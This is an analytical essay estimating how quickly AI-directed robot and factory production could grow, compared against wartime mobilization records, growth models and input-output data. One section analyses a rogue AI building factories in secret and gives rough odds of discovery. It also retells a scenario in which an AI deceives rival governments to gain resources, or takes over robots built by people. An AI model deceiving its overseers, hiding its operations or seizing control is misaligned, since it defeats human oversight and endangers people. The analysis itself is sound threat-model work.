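The car plants that made munitions in 1942 had most of their suppliers in the same country. Defence companies in the United States now depend on China for rare-earth magnets, circuit boards and other materials. RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026) reports that China banned exports of many critical minerals in 2025. Congress restricted Chinese materials in its defence act for fiscal year 2019, yet in December 2026 industry associations were still trying to delay bans due to take effect in January. The article supports the bans and presents the companies' motives unfavourably. But if the associations are right that their members can't comply, replacing these suppliers takes even longer than the article implies.

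Robots need many of the same materials, since strong, compact motors use rare-earth magnets. American weapons makers also have less room to expand than they used to. Cancian and colleagues found that replacing the stock of major weapons would take longer at 2020 production rates than at 1999 rates. Wartime American growth rates therefore probably overstate how fast an expansion based mainly in the United States could go today.

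Estimates based on wartime mobilization need less correction for China, because its robot makers have most of their suppliers nearby. Forethought's researchers discuss whether a country could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the race to industrial dominance. Judging by suppliers alone, that seems quite possible. An American AI would have to be far better than a Chinese one at directing production to make up for the magnet industry the United States lacks.

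### Guaranteed demand

Manufacturers in 1940 wouldn't build new plants until the government took most of the risk. Denain and Rivière point out that wartime output also fell sharply as soon as the orders ended. A government adviser can recommend orders, but someone has to approve the money. The Pentagon requested $113 billion for industrial capacity in its 2027 budget, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The request depended on a procedure that needs one party to control Congress. In November 2026 the president's party was about to lose both chambers, so a factory owner who expected that money would have had good reason to wait before building.

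Robot manufacturers might not need government orders. Denain and Rivière think that demand for robots that can replace manual workers could be far larger than any wartime programme. Strong demand is the wartime condition that an AI-directed expansion is most likely to have, and it could justify an estimate above the wartime rates. But this demand depends on the robots already working well. Until then, a company manager would have to persuade investors to pay for factories whose product nobody had yet proved useful.

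### Advanced chips

No wartime input was as hard to make as an advanced computer chip. A robot needs chips to move and see, and the AI that directs it needs many more. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced processors, began volume production at its first Arizona plant about three and a half years after construction started. Micron expects to take about as long or longer to produce its first memory wafers in Idaho. A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months, so engineers who change an early step may wait weeks to see the result. An AI could learn more from each trial, but it would still have to wait for the wafers to be processed.

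A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. It delivers only dozens of them a year and depends on a German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. In 1942 officials could at least decide which American plants got scarce machine tools, but an American president can't use the Defense Production Act to requisition a factory in Taiwan or the Netherlands.

Researchers disagree about whether chips would hold back a rapid expansion. Those who doubt it argue that chip plants are a small part of all the physical capital an economy needs, so builders could make up for long lead times by starting many plants at once. A simple formula gives the number of plants this would take. If a plant takes L months and chip output has to double every T months, the capacity under construction must equal the existing capacity multiplied by:

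2^(L/T) − 1

| Time to build and equip a plant | Output doubles every 12 months | Every 24 months | Every 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1.8 times existing capacity | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 36 months | 7 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 48 months | 15 | 3 | 1.5 |

If chip plants take three years to build, doubling capacity every year requires having seven times today's chip industry under construction at once. An economy that put everything into growth might be able to build that much, but ASML and other toolmakers would first have to expand just as much. New plants would also produce no chips for the first three years, so until then robot makers would have to rely on existing plants, those already under construction, and chips taken from other uses.

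Diverting chips from other products could meet much of the demand at first. The world makes more than a billion smartphones a year, so ten million robots with one comparable processor each would use less than 1 percent of that supply. The larger uncertainty is how much data-centre computing each robot would need. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that a million billion operations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain, with a plausible range from a hundredth of that to a hundred times as much. A current server with eight AI chips can do about 30 times the central figure. If each robot needed that central figure, ten million robots would need about 2.7 million AI chips, well within a year's production. At the top of the range they would need 270 million, and the chip shortage would be far worse than any shortage of gears.

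Chip supply is unlikely to prevent production of the first few million robots, but it could well limit the next hundred million unless someone starts building chip plants years in advance or AI comes to need much less computing power.

### If people would stop it

Factories are hard to hide because they need land, electricity, deliveries and workers, and their suppliers notice large orders. Suppose a rogue AI's plant has a 5 percent chance of being discovered each month. The chance that it stays secret for the 31 months an aircraft plant took to reach full operation is 0.95^31, or about 20 percent. If the AI builds three times as fast, the chance rises to about 60 percent. The 5 percent is only an illustration, and the real risk would probably grow with the project. The need for secrecy therefore limits how large a hidden industry can become, even if the AI can build quickly.

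The rogue AI in *AI 2027* works through existing institutions instead of building in secret. It avoids an open coup because people might still manage to shut it down. It tells the American armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs tell their government the same about the United States. Both countries then give the AIs the special economic zones, money and workers they need. A rogue AI using this strategy gains the powers of a government adviser by deception, and the wartime rates apply to it for as long as people believe it.

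A rogue AI could also wait for people to build robots for their own reasons and then take control of them. The ordinary forecast for human-directed production would then apply, with no adjustment for secrecy.

If people discovered the AI's plans, they would have strong reasons to cut off its power and supplies. Phillips reports that President Trump has cited the Defense Production Act as a way to restrain AI in an emergency, though experts warn that nobody has tested such laws on the most advanced systems. An AI that kept building openly after being discovered would be like a country at war without a population willing to work for it. Wartime growth rates would then be much too high an estimate for the AI, unless it already had enough robots to defend and run its factories.

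### Why the wartime record might be too slow

Wartime economies also had handicaps that a peaceful expansion would avoid. The American armed forces grew from 1.8 million people in 1941 to 9 million in 1943. About 55 million civilians were working or looking for work in 1943, so without those 7.2 million extra troops, the civilian labour force would have been about 13 percent larger. If each 1 percent increase in labour raises output by 0.7 percent, output would have been about 9 percent higher. If the aircraft industry had gained in proportion, an annual multiplier of 2.3 over those two years would have become about 2.4. The real difference was probably smaller, since many women and teenagers took jobs only because the men had left.

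Invasion did far more damage. Without the evacuation, Soviet aircraft factories might have reached their late-1942 output many months sooner. But the invasion was also why people worked through the night and accepted hunger. A forecaster can't remove the destruction from the Soviet record and assume the same urgency would remain.

Bombing is harder to correct for. German arms output kept growing until mid-1944 despite Allied air raids, and nobody can measure how much faster it would have grown without them. The American growth rates need no such correction, because no enemy bombed the factories. The United States did lose 733 merchant ships of more than 1,000 tons, and its yards did not build cargo ships faster than the enemy sank them until 1943. A peaceful robot programme would keep nearly everything it built, so its stock of robots would grow faster than a wartime fleet with the same output.

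Wartime planners also had no electronic computers to schedule parts or check drawings. Modern manufacturers have them, but American shell makers still took three years to double their output, so computers alone don't guarantee a fast scale-up. A forecaster who has already allowed for faster planning by AI would count the same time savings twice by adding a separate allowance for computers.

Denain and Rivière leave open whether the historical cases overstate or understate how fast robot production could grow. If an AI were advising a determined government in a country with strong suppliers, its advantages might roughly offset the wartime conditions it lacked. For a company in the United States, the lack of government authority and strong suppliers would probably matter more than keeping the workers who would have left for military service in a war.

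### Mobilizations that people forget

People looking for examples of rapid mobilization tend to find the successes. Forecasts about AI rarely mention the American effort in the First World War. In July 1917 a military board recommended building 22,000 aircraft within twelve months. By the armistice, 16 months later, industry had built 64 tanks and 11,754 aircraft, with spare parts for only about a third of the planes. In Italy, aircraft output barely grew during the Second World War.

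The American figures also show how much a mobilization's reputation depends on when the war ended. The number of American tanks rose from 64 at the armistice to 799 by the end of March 1919, less than five months later. The government's shipbuilding corporation had delivered 470 merchant ships by the armistice and finished 2,312 by 1922. If the war had lasted another year, historians might well have remembered the effort as a triumph. Production grew quickly once it began, but the lead time was too long, and a forecaster who collects only growth rates would miss this kind of failure.

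A sample that leaves out failures is a reasonable guide to how fast production could grow if an effort goes well, but a poor guide to how fast it probably will grow. Suppose output is equally likely to grow 2.3-fold a year, like that of American aircraft, or 1.3-fold a year, like that of American shells. After three years, it will have grown either about 12-fold or about 2.2-fold. The average is about 7-fold, but neither outcome is close to that, so a forecaster should report both.

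A better sample would include every programme with a public target, whether or not it succeeded. American factories met 80 percent of Roosevelt's aircraft target for 1942 and 69 percent of his target for 1943. In the First World War, they built 53 percent of the aircraft proposed in 1917, even with four extra months. In July 2026 the Army was getting 36 percent of the shells it wanted. These are only four results, and some targets were more ambitious than others, but none of the programmes delivered what its planners had asked for on time.

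## When robots build the factories

During the war, American industry could build more machines, but it had to find workers in the existing population. A child born in 1941 would not be old enough to run a lathe until the late 1950s, so factories hired the unemployed, brought in people who had not worked before, or took workers from each other. If robots could do all of industry's physical work, factories could build their own workers, and each new robot could help build the next factory.

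*Self-reproducing production* means automated factories and robots that together can build more of themselves without human labour, even if no single robot can copy itself. Forethought expects an array of factories to do this, some making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The array would have to include mines, steel mills and power stations as well as robot plants.

### A simple growth model

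Call an economy's factories, machines, robots and infrastructure its capital. Suppose this capital can produce goods worth as much as itself in T years, and people reinvest a share s of the output in more capital. If nothing wears out:

growth rate = s / T

doubling time = T ln 2 / s

If T is 2 years and people reinvest everything, capital doubles in 1.4 years. That is less than T because new machines start producing before the two years are up. If people reinvest 30 percent, doubling takes 4.6 years.

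The model works only if labour grows along with capital. With a fixed workforce and Field's weight of 0.3 for capital, doubling capital raises output by only 23 percent. T then lengthens from 2 years to 3.2, and lengthens again with every further doubling, so growth slows. Wartime economies faced this limit, but robots would remove it by supplying the additional labour.

If a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, the growth rate falls to s/T − δ. The table shows doubling times when T is 2 years.

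| Share of output reinvested | If nothing wears out | If a tenth of capital wears out each year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 2.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 30% | 4.6 years | 13.9 years |
| 20% | 6.9 years | Never |

Wear makes little difference to an economy that reinvests all its output, but an economy that reinvests 20 percent only replaces what wears out. Today's economy resembles the second. Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and that most reinvestment replaces worn-out capital. Building many more factories today would be pointless because nobody could staff them, but with robot workers it would make sense to reinvest far more.

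### Two rough estimates of about a year

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could double in number once AI can control them as well as people control their own bodies. They assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI to do the thinking.

One of Forethought's methods compares what factories produce with what the factories are worth. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis data it cites, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion in value in 2022 and had $5.4 trillion in physical capital. Forethought prints both figures in billions, which is clearly a mistake, since $5.4 billion would pay for only about a dozen shell plants like the one at Mesquite. Dividing capital by yearly value added gives a T of 2.1 years. The printed formula inverts this ratio, but the stated result of about two years is correct. Compounding shortens the doubling time to 1.4 years.

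They then adjust the two-year figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, though very determined companies have done it faster. The calculation also ignores human labour, which makes up roughly half the cost of producing capital, but they expect automated plants to make up for that by running day and night. They think better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4. They arrive at a doubling time of about a year or less.

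This method is simple, but it leaves out the capital in mines, power stations and railways, which manufacturers also need. It also counts bakeries and clothing factories, whose output can't become part of a new factory.

Their other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with good direction, produce twice as much per hour, so it would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would earn that back in five months.

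Davidson and Hadshar consider five months too short. The price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of its factory, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If robots doubled every year, new factories would have to pay for themselves in one year, and the factory cost per robot would rise tenfold. Building factories within weeks would add to the cost. These problems become small at a doubling time of around two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year or less, because robot makers would no longer have to pay human engineers and managers.

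They give the payback method less weight, and it does have a serious weakness. It values robot labour at today's wages, which are high because labour is scarce, and hundreds of millions of robots would make labour plentiful. Also, a robot that earns its price in five months has only earned enough money to buy the steel, gears and machine tools for its successor at present prices. It hasn't produced them.

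Davidson and Hadshar suggest an initial doubling time of "a few years" for the real world, where existing factories could help at first. They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. But the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

### Counting what every industry needs

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by Binder (posting as djbinder), replaces these rough ratios with input-output tables, the government's data on what industries buy from each other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then adopted it to study how quickly industry could mobilize again.

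The calculation is easiest to follow for an economy with one product. Suppose each dollar of output uses up a dollars of materials and energy, wears out d dollars of capital, and requires k dollars of capital. If people reinvest everything, each dollar of output has three uses:

1 = a + d + gk

so g = (1 − a − d) / k

If a is 0.50, d is 0.05 and k is 0.60, the growth rate g is 0.75 a year, and the economy doubles in about 11 months.

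Binder does the same for 398 sectors at once, with American data for 2017. He looks for the mix of industries that lets all of them grow at the same rate, because otherwise one industry would run short of something another makes. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest such rate. In an economy growing that fast, machinery would make up about 17 percent of output instead of today's 1 percent, and construction about 20 percent instead of 5.

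Binder's main assumption is that robots and AI can do all the work but production methods otherwise stay the same. He also assumes a robot body costs $30,000, and uses Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. The table adds one complication at a time. The doubling times, in months, follow from his growth rates.

| What the calculation includes | Plants used as they are now | Plants staffed around the clock | Plants running every hour of the week |
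|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder models round-the-clock staffing on wartime mobilization, with realistic stops for maintenance and tool changes. He expects an automated economy to operate between that and the last column, which no real plant could match. Before accounting for consumption, he therefore estimates 9 to 14 months. The last row depends on a standard economic model of how much people would save. Binder argues that competition would push saving up, since a country or company that reinvested only half its output would soon fall behind a rival that reinvested everything.

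The cost of robots has little effect on how fast the economy doubles. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1, assuming plants are used as much as they are now. At Binder's prices a robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy takes about a year to double because machinery, buildings and power supplies have to double too. Davidson and Hadshar's payback calculation therefore starts from one of the parts of the economy that can be reproduced fastest.

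These tables are much better evidence than a single ratio for all manufacturing, but they average together precise and simple products in the same sector, which could hide a shortage of one kind of gear. Binder also assumes a closed economy that makes every input at home, whereas the United States depends on China for rare-earth magnets and would first have to build the missing industries. His estimate agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both rely on data from the same government agency.

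### Starting from today's economy

A one-year doubling time applies only after the economy has changed its mix of industries. Today's economy has many shops and offices, few machine-tool plants and almost no autonomous robots. If automated industry started at 1 percent of the size of existing industry, doubled every year and received no outside help, it would take 6.6 years to match it.

Outside help would shorten this. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first. Underused factories would increase production, and more people might take factory jobs while the boom lasted. This resembles a wartime economy. In his model, electricity output takes four years to double and then only two to double again, because by then the economy is making much more of the equipment it needs.

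Robot production in Binder's model reaches tens of millions within a few years, above the 5 to 15 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière think parts makers could plausibly support by the end of 2030 under human direction. Many of Binder's robots would be mobile arms or self-driving excavators that don't need a humanoid's gears, so the two estimates may be compatible. But Binder also assumes that the planner, unlike real investors, knows from the first day what every industry will need.

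### Why this is a stronger claim than the wartime record

A one-year doubling time for robots and factories would be slower than the wartime growth of American aircraft output, which doubled by weight every 10 months. The fairer comparison is with aircraft plant, which grew 34-fold over the five years to 1944, or about one doubling a year. But aircraft plant started at 0.3 percent of all manufacturing plant, and the other 99.7 percent was available to supply its machine tools, metal and parts.

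Manufacturing plant as a whole grew only 1.6-fold over the same period, a doubling time of about seven years. If it had doubled every year, it would have grown 32-fold. Toolmakers, steel mills, railways and power stations would have had to expand as fast as the factories they served. No industry could have grown by taking resources from the others, because they would have been growing just as fast.

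Peacetime growth is slower still. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* puts growth in output per person in the most advanced economies at about 2 percent a year since 1900, which means doubling every 35 years. It defines "explosive growth" as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, while a one-year doubling means growth of 100 percent.

The wartime aircraft record therefore can't confirm that all capital could double in a year. It doesn't rule this out either, because wartime manufacturers had a nearly fixed workforce, while in self-reproducing production the workforce would grow as robots built more robots.

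### Construction time

Factories take time to build, and in a fast-growing economy that delay is expensive. Materials that sit in an unfinished building for a year could otherwise have helped produce a whole second set. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a simple formula for this. If output becomes working capital only after a delay of L years, and people reinvest everything, the growth rate g has to satisfy:

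g = e^(−gL) / T

The right side of the equation is 1/T, the growth rate without delay, reduced because the capital starting work today came from the smaller economy of L years ago. The table gives solutions for two values of T.

| Delay before new capital starts work | Doubling time if T is 12 months | Doubling time if T is 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 5 months |
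| 12 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| 24 months | 20 months | 10 months |

With a one-year construction delay, making capital four times as productive only halves the doubling time. Construction delays are therefore a modest objection to an estimated doubling time of a year or two but a strong one to an estimate of a few weeks.

Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Because a builder commits materials gradually, he counts the average delay as half the construction time, so a six-month delay means a building takes a year to construct. American aircraft plants took 31 months to reach full operation, which suggests longer delays, although part of that time was spent training workers, which might be unnecessary with robots. If the average delays were two years for buildings and six months for equipment, his doubling time with round-the-clock staffing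 would be 18 months. Slow construction would therefore delay and reduce rapid growth, but not prevent it.

### Raw materials and energy

Fast growth would force miners to use poorer deposits, where each tonne of metal takes more digging and machinery, but this looks like a small problem for the first few doublings. When *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need two to three times as much capital per tonne, its estimated doubling time lengthens by less than two weeks. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its costs have little effect on the total.

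Oil is scarcer, and building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. At the costs expected for 2030, replacing fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time with round-the-clock staffing from 11 months to 17 with nuclear power, or to 18 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage won't last through a night, so an economy that ran on solar would probably grow more slowly than this.

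Energy could become the tightest limit on growth. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long each industry takes to produce enough to replace its own capital, counting everything its suppliers use. A machine-tool maker needs about a month, while an electricity industry based on today's solar panels needs 1.6 years. An economy that depends on that electricity can't grow faster than 1/1.6, or about 63 percent a year. This is a more convincing objection to rapid growth than a general worry about running out of resources, because it specifies which industry is slow and by how much it limits growth.

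### Work and parts that robots can't supply

Robots might learn most industrial jobs but not all. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. With a one-year doubling time, that growth would take a little over four years. He expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then.

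This is a good answer if the remaining work is like tightening bolts in awkward places. It is less convincing if the work takes years to learn, such as grinding mirrors for chip-making machines, because a former shop assistant can't quickly take it over.

Parts could also limit growth. Suppose automated factories can't make one essential component, and ordinary suppliers double their output of it every three years. If suppliers initially make enough for an automated economy eight times its starting size, an economy that doubles every year will use up the surplus in about four and a half years. After that, it can double only every three years unless engineers find a substitute. Advanced chips are the most likely example because their plants take so long to build. The objection therefore matters much more for later doublings than for the first ones.

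### When wartime rates stop being informative

Wartime growth rates remain a useful guide as long as people do most of the work and automated industry can draw on a much larger ordinary economy. Automation loosens the limit on labour slowly at first. If robots do half of all the work of making capital goods, the same number of people can produce twice as much. They can produce ten times as much if robots do 90 percent of the work, and 20 times as much at 95 percent. A factory that runs without people changes little if its gear suppliers, toolmakers and builders still depend on human crews.

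Machine-tool and electricity output are more useful to a forecaster than the number of robots. If robot production doubles every nine months while electricity output grows by 5 percent a year, the expansion still resembles wartime aircraft production. But if output of machine tools, metals and electricity is doubling every year or two with hardly any new workers, wartime growth rates no longer apply.

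Automated industry may not grow faster than wartime aircraft production did. Aircraft makers could take metal and workers from the rest of the economy, but a self-reproducing industry would eventually run out of other industries to draw from. Robot production could easily grow faster in its first years, when it diverts resources from other industries, than it does later, when robots build everything. Wartime lead times stay useful for longer than wartime growth rates, because robots would also have to wait for concrete to set and machine tools to arrive.

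### Better methods and faster doubling

All these estimates hold technology fixed, which Binder considers too cautious. An automated factory would need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Its owners could build cheap machines that last a few years instead of thirty, since the economy would outgrow them by then. They could also use production methods that need more labour and less machinery. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* combines such changes and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

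Some of those methods date from around the time of the war. The maximum growth rate Binder calculates for the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because companies replaced workers with expensive machines. That made sense when wages were rising. With cheap robot labour, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and far more equipment. Binder admits each of these effects is uncertain. Combining the best methods of several decades in one economy would also be hard, so the one-year estimate rests on firmer evidence.

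Learning could speed up growth further. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots and their factories became twice as easy to make, they would multiply twice as fast. From learning curves in other industries, they expect this to happen after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and the three after that three months each. If this continued indefinitely, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so the learning curve has to flatten at some point. It may also start out flatter than they assume, because Lafond and colleagues attributed only about half of wartime cost reductions to experience.

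Economists have a similar argument about ideas. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that a larger economy also innovates more, so basic growth models predict accelerating growth once AI automates labour. Epoch AI considers this strong evidence but thinks other bottlenecks may be holding growth back. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* accepts that AI will speed up scientific and technological progress but differs from such growth forecasts "by orders of magnitude". This dispute doesn't settle whether a one-year doubling is possible, because Binder's calculation requires no new ideas once capable robots exist.

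### The comparison with living things

The case for doubling times of days or weeks relies mainly on biology. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Forethought cites fruit flies as evidence that something with a brain, able to respond to its surroundings, can reproduce within days. Smaller things also tend to reproduce faster, partly because they have more surface area per gram through which to absorb material. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect very small machines to replace large robots eventually, and take days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time.

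However, living things have a much easier job than an industrial economy. A fruit fly lives on sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, while robots would have to start from ore. Algae do start from simple materials, and the fastest double every couple of hours. But Binder points out that they can't generate electricity, hold a large structure steady or send energy over long distances. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that small machines might multiply first and then switch to building complicated ones. Nobody knows how to design such machines, so biology shows that fast reproduction is physically possible, but not that AI could soon achieve it in industry.

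Binder's design for a fast-reproducing solar grid is a more useful test because it includes a list of materials. Current solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, and much of their weight is there to help them survive outdoors for decades. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* replaces them with thin plastic films that last one year. Such a grid could double in as little as 16 days, counting batteries, a 1,000-kilometre power line, and the factories and their construction.

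This limit applies only to energy supply. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could well be slower to reproduce. He designed the grid with help from the AI system Claude, and nobody has built it. It depends on a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet produce at scale. Expanding it to about five times the world's present power use would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, so its makers would have to extract iodine from seawater and find a design without caesium.

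Davidson and Hadshar also check whether the Earth has room for enough doublings to reach such speeds. Five percent of the sunlight reaching the planet could power 100 trillion robots that each used 100 watts, about as much as a human body. That is a billion times the number of humanoids built so far. Extending their learning curves over that range reduces a one-year doubling time to a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on moderate ones, and less than a second on the most optimistic. Since no factory could assemble a robot in under a second, the learning curve must stop holding somewhere in that range, but the calculation doesn't show where.
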